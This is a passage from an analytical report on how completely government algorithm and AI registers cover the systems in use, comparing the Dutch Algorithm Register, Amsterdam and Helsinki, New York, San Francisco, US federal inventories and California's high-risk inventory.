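The annual report also leaves out independent agencies, such as the UWV. The UWV and the police were the two heaviest users of AI in the audit office's survey, with 33 of the 120 systems in use between them, and neither is included in the count that shows the promise was kept. They may well have registered their high-risk systems, but the ministries' clean result is not evidence that they did.

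The ministries met the deadline according to their own figures, and they decided for themselves which algorithms fell into the category. The result may be correct, but it is much weaker evidence than the audit office got by asking for a list first and then checking the register. Nobody appears to have repeated that exercise since 2024.

The annual report also presents 2025 as a good year for impactful algorithms, with 160 new entries compared with 89 the year before. The increase came from the finance ministry, which added 123, up from 40 in 2024. All the other ministries together added 37, down from 49. Several of them had little left to register by their own count, but the education ministry, which had 100 on its list at the start of the year, registered none.

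Finance deserves credit for the work, but it still had 62 impactful algorithms to register. It had planned to finish everything except the benefits agency's algorithms in 2025. At most 21 of the 62 could have been benefits algorithms that the ministry already knew about in June, so at least 41 were either late or newly found. Newly found ones would be a partly good sign, because they would mean the ministry was still looking.

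The ministries' 168 new high-risk and impactful entries account for only about a quarter of the roughly 630 entries the register gained in 2025. The rest came from other public bodies and from algorithms that ministries published voluntarily.

### What the entries tell an outsider

The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties conceded in the annual report that having many entries does not make the government transparent if the entries are poor. It had therefore asked the central government's internal auditor, the Auditdienst Rijk (ADR), to look at their quality. The ADR examined 37 entries from ten central government organizations, and its report came out on October 23, 2026.

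The administrative fields were almost always right, as Gemeente.nu reported, but the substantive fields mostly did not follow the publication standard, the register's instructions for what each field should contain. Organizations should use the "considerations" field to weigh the case for and against using the algorithm, but they listed almost only advantages. The field for impact tests was empty in two thirds of cases, and an outsider could not follow a third of the entries.

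The sample of 37 entries is less than 3 percent of the register, and a third of it is only about 12 entries. But it came from central government, which has had more help with its entries than most public bodies, for instance from the justice ministry's project group. Small municipalities with two or three entries each are unlikely to have done better.

As in the American inventories, a blank can mean either that no test was done or that nobody recorded it. The audit office's 2024 survey suggests that missing tests are common. Of the 287 AI systems then in use or being tested, organizations said they had assessed the risks of 132, had not assessed 81, and did not know about the other 74. Even among the high-risk systems, a third had no assessment. The comparison with the register is rough because the survey included early experiments, which some organizations thought it was too soon to assess.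 Still, if organizations had not assessed half of their systems, better form-filling alone would not fix the blanks.

A second ADR study, published the same day, supports the same conclusion. It looked at how eight central government organizations used the Algoritmekader, the government's collection of rules and advice for using algorithms responsibly. Six had hardly known about it beforehand. Only three could largely show that their algorithm complied with European data protection law, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators tied to their purpose. Officials who have to describe such algorithms for the public therefore have very little existing documentation to use.

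The ADR also found confusion about who should write the entry. When one organization builds an algorithm and another uses it, each can assume that the other will register it. Half of the ten organizations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought. The auditors advised the interior ministry to issue clear guidelines on who should register an algorithm. They also described one organization that assigns responsibility for each algorithm separately, instead of for the organization as a whole, which takes more work but brings responsibility closer to the people who use the algorithm.

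The register has more than twice as many entries as in January 2025, so the parent who suspects discrimination is more likely to find the algorithm. But the entry will probably give a name, a contact address and a list of benefits, with nothing about whether anyone has tested the algorithm for bias.

### The benefits agency's missing algorithm

The benefits agency, whose false fraud accusations led to the register, is among the slowest to fill it. In June 2025 it had 26 impactful algorithms, some of them groups of related ones, and another 20 that it intended to publish for other reasons, but it had published only five. The Ministerie van Financiën attributed the delay partly to new algorithms under development and partly to a staff shortage. Under the revised plan, the agency would publish 11 impactful algorithms in 2025 and the rest in 2026.

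That gave the agency until the end of 2026, a year longer than the tax authority and customs. On December 5, 2026, Dagblad010 reported that *Persoonlijk begeleiden*, the agency's algorithm for finding parents who may need help, was still not in the register. The agency could still meet its deadline. But it had used the algorithm since 2022, and the national audit office had publicly criticized it in May 2025, a month before the ministry sent its plan to parliament. If the agency was registering its algorithms in order of importance, this one should have been among the first.

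An entry would have been useful to parents deciding whether to accept help from this agency. The algorithm had brought the great majority of those who accepted help to the agency's attention, and colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes of their conversations. A good register entry could have explained how the agency selected parents and what it did with their data.

The deadline may not apply to *Persoonlijk begeleiden*. The finance ministry's letter defines an impactful algorithm as one that affects the people or organizations involved, which would seem to include this one. The government's annual report describes it more narrowly, as an algorithm with direct legal consequences for citizens, and an offer of help arguably has none. If the agency put *Persoonlijk begeleiden* among the 20 algorithms in the lower category, the ministry had promised only to publish it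 at some point after the others.

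## Have city registers done better?

Municipalities have supplied most of the entries in the Dutch register. *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study of the ten largest Dutch municipalities, reports that municipalities had 662 of the register's 1,074 entries, or 61 percent, in September 2025. Ministries had contributed only 4 percent by the end of 2024, according to Open State. But there are 342 municipalities, so they can supply most of the entries even if many list nothing. More public bodies respond when city lists are compulsory, as in New York, though it is unclear whether these lists miss fewer systems.

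### The first two registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki put their registers online in September 2020, before any national government had a similar one. They were probably the first in the world, according to Wray's *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (2020). The Finnish company Saidot built both, as the trade site ShortTermRentalz reported, and each city chose what to include.

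Helsinki's register started with a library stock system and several chatbots, which recommended books or answered questions about health, pregnancy and parking. Amsterdam's started with three algorithms. One checked whether drivers had paid for parking, and another sorted residents' complaints about public space by looking for words such as "waste." The third helped inspectors decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate. A city official promised that Amsterdam would extend the register to all its algorithms, according to Johnson's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency*.

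In 2021 Helsinki's register had five entries and Amsterdam's still had three. By June 2026 Amsterdam had 69 entries in the national register. It is less clear how much Helsinki's register has grown. The City of Helsinki says in *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* that its register covers all the AI systems the city currently uses and is constantly updated, but only an independent count could confirm that the register is complete.

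### Did the contested systems stay out?

Less than a month after the launch, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the two registers in an editorial letter. He thought negative ideas about AI were keeping society from benefiting from it, and that registers could help make AI "just another public utility." Residents would be able to watch the systems and so have a say in how they behaved. The lists were short, but he expected that cities could easily add more services.

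In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) replied that this was premature. The two registers had eight entries between them, and none concerned welfare or policing, where algorithms have done some of the worst harm. Cath and Jansen doubted that the cities would ever add their most sensitive systems, since the cities decided what to list. Amsterdam had even removed two entries from its front page during 2021, including one about an experiment with recognizing people's gait to enforce social distancing.

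Their main worry was that a short register could leave residents with a worse picture of government AI than no register at all, because listing library chatbots and leaving out fraud detection makes it look harmless. This was a little unfair to Amsterdam, whose register included a holiday rental algorithm that helped decide which homes inspectors looked into, but it was a mostly accurate description of the two lists in 2021.

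Amsterdam's current entries only partly support the criticism. Contrary to what Cath and Jansen expected, the city's voluntary register now includes a contested policing project, a program for young people whom the city considers at risk of committing crimes. But the program no longer uses ProKid+, an algorithm that predicted which of them were more likely to offend, and Bagchi found that the entry did not make clear what kind of algorithm was involved.

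Amsterdam's total is also hard to interpret. Of the 66 entries it had in September 2025, 46 described active algorithms, nine retired ones and 11 systems under development. One current entry in the Algorithm Register gives a general overview of the city's image recognition, including software that detects waste. This entry inflates the total if the uses it covers also have their own entries, and otherwise counts several systems as one. The entry's impact assessment field is empty.

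Cath and Jansen also pointed out that a city register covers only the city's own systems. Amsterdam's entry on crowd monitoring did not mention that the police were testing face recognition in the same places, and its parking entry left out the scanning cars that private companies operate. The national register partly solves this problem because the police and other public bodies can publish there too, but it still doesn't cover private companies.

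### How many Dutch municipalities take part

In February 2024, the four largest cities and about forty other municipalities had entries in the national Algorithm Register, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024). By June 5, 2026, 194 of the 342 municipalities had entries, another 90 had joined but showed no entries, and 58 had not joined. The number with entries more than quadrupled in a little over two years without a general legal duty to publish, but 43 percent of municipalities still had none.

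Smaller places account for most of the recent growth. Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht had 118 of the 291 entries (41 percent) in February 2024 and 185 of 1,450 (13 percent) in June 2026. The typical municipality that publishes has three entries.

The table shows the ten largest municipalities. The first column of figures comes from Bagchi and the second from the register.

| Municipality | Entries, September 2025 | Entries, June 2026 |
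|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | 69 |
| Rotterdam | 18 | 28 |
| The Hague | 37 | 43 |
| Utrecht | 41 | 45 |
| Eindhoven | 2 | 6 |
| Groningen | 15 | 15 |
| Tilburg | 13 | 13 |
| Almere | 1 | 15 |
| Breda | 0 | 2 |
| Nijmegen | 0 | 4 |

Eindhoven, Almere, Breda and Nijmegen had three entries between them in September 2025 and 27 by June 2026. Bagchi's study, which came out in November and named all four, may have pushed them to publish, but they may have been about to do so anyway. Nijmegen, for example, had announced in May 2024 that it would take part.

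Size doesn't fully explain how many entries a municipality has. Asten, a small municipality, has 13, as many as Tilburg. Zwolle and Dordrecht, both much bigger than Asten, have none.

### What studies of the municipalities found

The best evidence on coverage comes from Rotterdam, where the city's audit office looked for algorithms itself instead of relying on the register. In 2024 it found more than 60 that might be risky, some of them very advanced. The register then listed 20, eight of which the city rated as high-risk, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. Even if the auditors had found all 20, the register covered at most a third of the algorithms they identified. Some of the 60 may have proved harmless, but outsiders can't easily check that if the city doesn't list them.

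Utrecht seems to do much better. In December 2025 its audit office, Rekenkamer Utrecht, reported in *Risicobeheersing bij gebruik algoritmes moet beter* that the public register included all 45 algorithms the city considered impactful. But the city does not explain how it decides which algorithms are impactful, so its full coverage, like the ministries', depends on its own classification. The audit office also found the entries too vague and not current enough, particularly on risks.

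The two results are not directly comparable. Rotterdam's auditors asked which algorithms might be risky, while Utrecht's figure covers only those the city itself judged impactful. Rotterdam's coverage might have looked far better if its auditors had relied on their city's judgment in the same way.

To find systems that the register might have missed, Bagchi used freedom of information requests to ask the ten cities for impact assessments of algorithms that detect fraud or profile people by risk. Only four cities supplied usable documents, covering 11 algorithms, seven of which looked for people breaking rules. Breda and The Hague had sent nothing after more than six months. Tilburg had 13 algorithms in the register but no impact assessments to send.

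Many of the cities struggled to work out which impactful algorithms they were using. Eindhoven first told Bagchi that the request was too large and that only one employee knew about the algorithms. A month later, the city said it had no such algorithms. That may be true, but then it is odd that the city first considered the request too large.

Some gaps in the register have causes other than poor records. Nijmegen had no entries, but it was the only city to send the documents within the legal deadline of four weeks, according to *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025) by Bits of Freedom, the digital rights group that published Bagchi's study. Nijmegen evidently knew about the algorithms it sent documents on and was willing to disclose them, even though it hadn't registered them.

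Breda's empty list was more worrying because it could mislead readers into thinking the city used no algorithms. The investigative outlet Follow the Money had found in 2024 that the city combined data to look for fraud and crime in poor neighborhoods, and that officials then made intrusive home visits. The city told the outlet that it had continued even though it knew it had no legal basis.

In smaller municipalities, a short list can be close to complete. The research firm Dialogic (2024), working for the audit office of the small town of IJsselstein, found only four active algorithms in the municipal teams and regional bodies it examined. IJsselstein hasn't joined the register.

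An audit doesn't guarantee that a municipality will publish, either. *Onderzoek naar algoritmes in het Groene Hart*, a study for the regional audit office Groene Hart Rekenkamer, examined algorithm use in four municipalities in 2022 and 2023. It covered two cases in Zuidplas, one of them software for civil registration. Three years later Zuidplas and Gouda still hadn't joined the register, while Waddinxveen had one entry and Bodegraven-Reeuwijk had two.

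### New York's compulsory list

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 35* (2022) requires city agencies to report every year on the "algorithmic tools" they use. *Null Compliance* (2024) is about a separate law on hiring algorithms, including those used by private employers.

The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation collects the answers and publishes them. Agencies only have to report tools that meet all three criteria set out in its *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The tool must use machine learning or a similar method of data analysis, it must make or support decisions about policies, and those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, safety, benefits or other interests.

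| Year | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

Of the 58 agencies that took part in 2025, 39 reported that they had nothing to list. Some of these reports are easy to believe, such as the one from the Public Design Commission. Others came from large bodies that make decisions about many people, including the Department of Finance, the Department of Probation and the Housing Authority. An auditor would do well to start with those.

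City officials describe the law as a success. At a council hearing in October 2024, Alex Foard of the technology office said that compliance had been 100 percent in all four years, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024). That presumably means every agency replied, which is an achievement, but an agency can reply and still overlook half its tools.

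Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez pointed out at the hearing that the city's reports before the one for 2023 had given both the number of tools identified and the number reported. The difference showed how many tools the city had found but left off the list, which would have helped outsiders judge the replies. Foard said the change reflected the move from an earlier executive order to the new law. The law gave the duty to report a stronger legal basis, but the public lost its best clue to how much the three-part test excludes.

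As in the federal inventories, some of the growth may come from the larger number of agencies now taking part. In 2024 the city was working with 45 agencies and had just brought in 24 more offices (citymeetings.nyc, *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools*, 2024).

The New York list includes the kind of system that Cath and Jansen expected cities to leave out. The child welfare agency reported six tools for 2025, several of which score children or families by risk. One ranks open investigations by the likelihood that officials will confirm severe physical or sexual abuse within two years. Each year, a quality assurance team uses the ranking to choose about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 cases for extra review. The entry describes the training data and explains that caseworkers never see the scores. It gives no error rate and doesn't compare results for different groups of families, but it is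 far more informative than Amsterdam's entry on its youth program.

The technology office has also improved the form in response to meetings with residents in Queens libraries in 2025, which drew only 10 to 30 people each. It asked agencies for more detail about data and vendors, and added questions about how often they use each tool and how much the tool does without human approval.

No independent count shows how many tools are missing. The state comptroller's audit of the city's AI governance, cited in a data profile by the City of New York (2025), dates from 2023, so it cannot show whether the 2025 returns are complete.

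### San Francisco's central team

San Francisco has both a legal duty to keep an AI inventory and a central team that helps fill it. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2024) passed an AI transparency ordinance that made the city's chief information officer responsible for a public inventory. The Board noted that most departments had their own IT units and that the central technology department generally did not know which AI they used. An emerging technologies team works with departments to fill the inventory, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Responsible Use of AI in City Government*.

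San Francisco's departments and vendors have to answer 22 standard questions about each AI system. The inventory leaves out AI that the city uses only for internal administration or cybersecurity. The first release was preliminary, and the city promised a comprehensive list by January 2026. On February 1, 2026, the City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)* was still described as preliminary on its dataset page, though the city may just not have updated the description. If it did miss the deadline, that would suggest that even a city with a law and a dedicated team needs more than a year or so to find out what AI its departments use.

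### Law, size or staff?

A legal duty is the best predictor of whether public bodies respond at all. Every participating New York agency filed a return, while 148 Dutch municipalities have no entries, and readers can't tell which of them have no algorithms and which haven't checked.

It is much less clear that a duty produces fuller lists. Only a third of the New York agencies listed any tools, compared with 57 percent of Dutch municipalities, although many of the New York agencies are small commissions with narrow jobs. New York has about nine times as many people as Amsterdam but lists 86 tools to Amsterdam's 69. Amsterdam's list shows that a voluntary register can be long if a city takes it seriously. These figures aren't evidence that New York is hiding more, because its three-part test is stricter and Amsterdam includes retired and unfinished systems.

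City size mostly predicts how many algorithms a city's register lists. All of the ten largest Dutch municipalities now publish something, compared with 55 percent of the rest. But large cities also use more algorithms, so a longer list doesn't mean better coverage. The register of Rotterdam, the country's second-largest city, missed at least two thirds of the potentially risky algorithms that the city's auditors found.

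A dedicated team plausibly helps, but this is hard to test. New York's technology office surveys every agency each year and prepares the answers for publication, which probably explains some of the detail in its entries. Rotterdam has made a named algorithm expert responsible for its register, with input from the people who run each process. Rotterdam's entries in the national register rose from 11 to 28 in a little over two years, but Amsterdam added more in the same period.

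These cases can't separate the three explanations. New York is large and has both a law and a central office, so its results could come from any of the three. The Dutch municipalities offer a better test because they work under the same national rules but differ widely in size and staffing. Auditors could count the algorithms in a random sample of municipalities, using the approach Rotterdam's auditors took, and check whether those with someone in charge of the register had listed a larger share.

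## Do unclear definitions keep systems out?

A definition can keep a system off a list in two ways. Staff may be unable to tell whether a tool counts as AI, or they may know that it does and put it in a class that carries fewer duties. Confused staff tend to list some tools that don't belong and leave out others that do, while the mistakes of staff who pick the easier class are mostly omissions.

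### What counts as AI?

The US inventories depend on two definitions, one of "use case" and one of "AI". OMB's 2025 guidance defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to carry out an agency's mission, improve its decisions or give the public a particular benefit. Those purposes cover nearly anything an agency would deliberately do, so whether a system belongs in the inventory depends mostly on the definition of AI.

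Congress supplied that definition in a 2019 defense act, as a list of five overlapping descriptions. One covers systems that learn from data. Another covers systems "designed to act rationally," which few officials could confidently apply to a piece of software. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) added practical rules. Software that only follows rules written by people is not AI. No system is too simple to count, however small its model or dataset. AI also counts when it is built into another product or works under human supervision.

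These rules still leave hard cases. Suppose an agency scores grant applications with a spreadsheet. If staff chose the weights themselves, the spreadsheet only follows human rules and stays off the inventory. If an analyst fitted the weights to past decisions, it is a simple statistical model and arguably belongs on it. The two could look identical, and an official who inherits one may not know how the weights were set.

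A rules engine is easier to classify because the 2024 rules exclude it. This software applies if-then conditions to decide, for example, whether someone qualifies for a payment. A badly written rule can still deny a benefit to as many people as a badly trained model can. The Dutch register accepts rules engines, so the same program could belong on one country's list but not the other's.

It can be unclear how many inventory entries a chatbot inside office software needs. Vought's M-25-21 memo applies to the part of a product that relies on AI, not to the whole product, so an agency should report the chatbot but not the word processor around it. But staff may use the chatbot to draft letters, summarize reports and write code, and each of those could be a separate use case.

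Agencies have answered such questions differently. Federal employees told Brookings that some agencies listed the statistical programming languages R and Stata as use cases, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. Some agencies listed the same tool several times for different offices and classified it differently each time. Published explanations can also be confusing. The web page for EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* defines a use case as a scenario but illustrates the term with the five descriptions of AI systems.

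This confusion clearly makes the inventories inconsistent, but there is less evidence that it leaves many systems out. R and Stata are surplus entries, if anything, and so were the research projects that GAO found in the 2022 lists. The best-documented omissions mostly had other causes. The Small Business Administration had searched only one office, and the 66 uses that DHS left out of its public reporting were on its own internal list, so DHS staff had already recognized them as AI. The IRS may be a partial exception, since GAO had to tell it to clarify for staff that contracted AI counts.

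### A form for everyday tools

In 2025 OMB moved the office chatbot from the main inventory to a separate form for 20 common uses, such as writing code, sorting email and transcribing meetings. OMB considered it impracticable to list every AI feature in commercial software individually, but the statute did not allow agencies to omit those features entirely. An agency can report each use on the form once, even if many offices have it, and must publish the results alongside its main inventory.

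This is a sensible trade, because without the form a large department might have to file hundreds of nearly identical entries about drafting memos, which hardly anyone would read. But the form collects less detail than an ordinary entry. An agency where two people write code with AI can certify the same use as one where thousands do, and neither has to fill in the usual fields on training data or personal information.

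A high-impact use needs its own entry even if it is on the list of common uses. That list includes transcribing a virtual meeting or interview, which covers weekly staff meetings but also interviews that can decide someone's future. In the 2024 survey by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch audit office, one system that organizations rated as high-risk was used to transcribe and translate interviews in migration cases. A US agency with a similar tool would either tick a box on the form or complete a full entry with nine extra risk questions, depending on whether it judged the tool to be high-impact. The form reduces confusion about what to list, but it matters more how agencies classify each use.

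### From "significantly influence" to "principal basis"

In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's two classes, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, with a single high-impact category, as the White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) announced. The old classes covered uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. AI is now high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to services, or health and safety.

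The new test is narrower. Suppose a program scores benefit claims for fraud, and an officer investigates the claims with the highest scores. The score significantly influences who comes under suspicion. Whether it is also a principal basis depends on which decision the agency considers. The choice to open a file rests almost entirely on the score, but the finding of fraud may rest on what the officer discovers. An agency that considers only the finding can honestly answer that the score is not a principal basis.

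Brookings found that agencies read the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that uses presumed high-impact were not high-impact whenever the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, also part of DHS, labeled such uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis for action. Customs and Border Protection's reading seems closer to the wording, because a decision can have more than one principal basis.

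Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. One called it high-impact and the other did not. Officials have used PATTERN to help decide who is eligible for early release. The lower classification seems wrong for that purpose, though the second office may use the tool for something else. Neither entry described how the department controls the risks.

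To find out how the new test affected existing systems, Brookings matched just over 1,000 use cases in the 2024 inventory to entries in the 2025 one by agency and name. The table shows what happened to their risk labels.

| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Matched use cases |
|---|---|
| Kept the label | 175 (85 percent of those that had it) |
| Lost the label | 32 |
| Gained the label | 8 |

Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Some of the downgraded uses help FBI field offices triage threats. Agencies justified at least 17 of the 32 downgrades, or about 8 percent of the matched uses that had the label in 2024, by saying the output was not the principal basis for a decision. The eight uses that gained the label included some in health care billing and diagnosis.

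So the change of wording did not empty the category, at least among the 207 uses that Brookings could match. Agencies had flagged 351 uses in 2024, and the other 144 may have ended or changed names. This comparison also can't show how the test affected new uses, which had no earlier label. Across the whole 2025 inventory, agencies decided that 110 presumed high-impact uses were not high-impact, about one for every four that they labeled high-impact.

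High-impact uses fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent of the whole inventory, but this is weak evidence of avoidance because NASA's newly listed research projects increased the total. If none of NASA's entries was high-impact, excluding the agency would raise the 2025 share to 14 percent.

Some of the downgrades are probably correct under the new test, but outsiders can't easily check, and OMB now asks agencies to publish less about these decisions. In 2024, agencies that decided a presumed use did not belong in the class had to list those decisions on their websites. The 2025 reporting guidance doesn't ask for a separate list, so readers have to look for the decisions in the inventory itself. It still requires public summaries of waivers, which excuse a high-impact use from particular safeguards.

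### The 2026 memo on hiring tools

Federal rules presume that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) explained when agencies could decide otherwise. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) names four groups of uses that are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analyzing completed hiring.

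Applicant evaluation is the contested group because it includes screening résumés and summarizing candidates. Kupor argued that if an official reads the application, judges it independently and can justify the result from the documents, the basis for the decision is the official's review rather than the AI summary. The memo applies similar reasoning to AI that scores and ranks candidates.

Under Kupor's memo, an agency must treat a tool as high-impact if officials in practice approve its output without checking the underlying record, even if a human signs off. An official with 500 applications and a neat summary of each will be tempted to rely on the summaries, but a classification made before anyone uses the tool can't take account of that. The memo requires some checks on tools in the lower class, such as whether they apply veterans' preference correctly, but the full safeguards, including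 an impact assessment, apply only if the agency has chosen the higher class.

In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the memo's clear instructions but worried that a tool could strongly influence who gets a job and still not be subject to the safeguards. Many agencies had concluded in their latest inventories that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't directly make a decision.

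OPM saw the opposite problem. Its chief information officer, Starr, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Starr argued that an employee who tries a new tool risks accusations of misusing AI, while other parts of the agency get the benefit of faster hiring. OPM wants agencies to adopt more AI, so it has a reason to stress overcaution, but the argument is plausible. It suggests that agencies do not always favor the lower classification, since staff who are nervous about a tool can call it high-impact and avoid using it. An agency that already has the tool and wants to keep it probably has the opposite incentive.

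### The Dutch tax authority's empty category

The EU AI Act creates a similar incentive, as the Algemene Rekenkamer warned in its 2024 survey. Below the high-risk class, limited-risk systems mainly have to be transparent to users, and minimal-risk systems have no further duties under the act. Organizations put 155 of their 287 current systems in the minimal class and 60 in the limited class. The auditors did not check the ratings, so the survey can't show whether anyone acted on the incentive.

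The audit does contain signs of honest uncertainty about how to classify systems. Three organizations rated their fingerprint comparison systems differently, one as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. The auditors pointed out that the organizations might be using the systems for different purposes, and the risk class depends on the purpose under the act. Another organization had classified its systems provisionally and expected to change some ratings after a proper assessment.

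The tax authority put 84 algorithms in category B and none in category A, the high-risk class (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2025), which looks suspicious at first. Customs, the benefits agency and the ministry's policy department also left category A empty. The classification mattered because the ministries' shared 2025 deadline applied only to high-risk AI.

A tax authority might have no high-risk AI for good legal reasons. An algorithm that only follows written rules isn't AI under the act, however much it affects people. The act's preamble also says that AI that tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. An algorithm that selects tax returns for inspection could therefore be important to taxpayers and still belong in category B.

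The benefits agency's zero is more surprising, because AI that assesses whether people can get benefits is a standard example of high-risk AI. But a program that only applies the law to calculate someone's allowance is not AI. If the agency's 26 groups of impactful algorithms all work that way, its answer is correct. The ministry's letter gives only totals, so members of parliament could not tell from it which algorithms were rule-based and which had learned from data.

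### How California went from none to six

Rating a system below high-risk matters most in California, where the state's list covers only high-risk systems. Federal agencies normally still list a use they have downgraded, but a California agency that decides a system isn't high-risk doesn't report it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Assembly Bill 302, in October 2023. It requires the state's technology department to inventory every year the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy, or have proposed to. The broad definition covers systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. A system that only provides a score or recommendation for such decisions is covered, even if its output is not the principal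 basis for them.

For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies the definition and a form, and sent weekly reminders. According to its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 agencies (97 percent) replied, and all of them reported having no systems that met the definition.

CalMatters (2025), a news outlet that covers state government, compared this result with what was already public. The corrections department used COMPAS, an algorithm that scores people in prison. The employment department had used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters when it paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the fraud-scoring algorithm.

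Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies were responsible for interpreting the law and that the department knew only what they reported to it. Three analyses by legislative staff had estimated that assessing high-risk algorithms in state government would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more, which seems inconsistent with the state having none. However, those analyses concerned a different bill, and Porat suggested that they might have reflected future plans.

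The California Department of Technology published its second list in June 2026. The *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) includes six systems in use, one in development and one discontinued trial.

| System in use | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Assesses the needs of people in prison and guides their rehabilitation |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts a felony arrest within three years of release |
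| Parole violation system | Corrections | Recommends sanctions, and whether to end someone's parole |
| Proctorio | State university | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| Turnitin's AI detector | State university | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment | Sorts unemployment claims by risk of fraud |

Not all of these systems were new. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reported that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. Both surveys used the same legal definition, so a change in the law can't explain why the count rose from zero to six.

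The law's wording is hard to blame for the corrections department's first answer. The law names criminal justice and covers even systems that only assist a decision. The department's static risk assessment can do more than assist, because anyone with the highest score is ineligible for its community reentry programs. The employment department had a slightly better excuse, since unemployment benefits are not among the six areas the law names, but the word "including" introduces those areas, so they are examples rather than a complete list.

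The technology department said it found more systems because it evaluated the answers more thoroughly and met with agencies, KPBS reported. It had drawn up questions based on the law, such as whether the relevant features were switched on and whether the output affected people. But according to the second report, the department met with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Those meetings could lead it to confirm or remove an entry, but were unlikely to uncover a system at an agency that had reported nothing. Something else must have prompted the corrections and employment departments to report. It could have been the technology department's more detailed instructions or the coverage by CalMatters, which had named both COMPAS and the fraud scores a year earlier.

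The meetings did help correct mistakes in the other direction. Six agencies withdrew seven systems that they had first reported as high-risk, and the technology department agreed in each case. Most of the reasons are convincing. One system was a cybersecurity tool, two supported general transportation research, and another was a camera system at the California Science Center whose AI features were off. The Department of Rehabilitation gave a weaker reason for withdrawing its "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" system. It said the system only compiled data, which the law excludes. But the law covers data analytics and statistical modeling, and the department's short explanation didn't include why the system's name mentions analytics and modeling.

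Mistakes in both directions suggest that some California agencies were unsure what to report. If so, clearer instructions should help. The federal inventories offer some support for this, since Brookings attributes part of their growth to OMB's clarifications in 2024 and 2025. But clearer instructions can also shorten a list, as they did at NASA in 2024, and they do little when an agency understands the definition and still reports nothing.

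California's second survey did little to address that problem. Of the 175 agencies that replied, 165 reported no high-risk systems from the start, and the published procedure includes no interviews with them. That answer is plausible for many of them, such as the Landscape Architects Technical Committee, but the 165 also include the Department of Motor Vehicles, the Department of Social Services and the Franchise Tax Board, which collects the state's income tax.

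## Do governments know which AI they have bought?

An agency can understand the definition of AI and still leave a system off its inventory because nobody there knows that the software it bought contains AI. This gap could be large, since governments buy much of the AI they use.

### How much of the AI is bought

More than 1,600 of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 US inventory include information about how the system was developed. Brookings found that contractors had built about 63 percent of these systems, alone or with agency staff. The share was 72 percent for deployed uses, while uses not yet deployed split about evenly between contractors and in-house teams. Brookings suggests that agencies may be building more AI themselves than before, or may be able to make prototypes but need a vendor to deploy them.

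The other 2,000 or so entries lack this information, so contractors could have worked on anywhere from 28 to 84 percent of the whole list. These figures cover only the systems that agencies listed. Agencies probably overlook bought systems more often than ones their own staff wrote, in which case bought systems make up a larger share of the AI in use than of the inventory.

Local governments depend on vendors even more. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves.

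### From contract to inventory

Suppose a city signs a five-year contract for software that manages housing complaints. The contract doesn't mention AI because the software has none. In the third year, the vendor adds a feature that ranks complaints by urgency. The price stays the same, so the purchasing department has nothing to approve. Caseworkers notice a new column on their screens, but nobody has asked them to report such changes. The official who keeps the AI inventory searches the city's contracts for "artificial intelligence" and doesn't find this one.

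The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, similarly got a chatbot with software it bought to track building maintenance. Officials said the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra that GSA had not required, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

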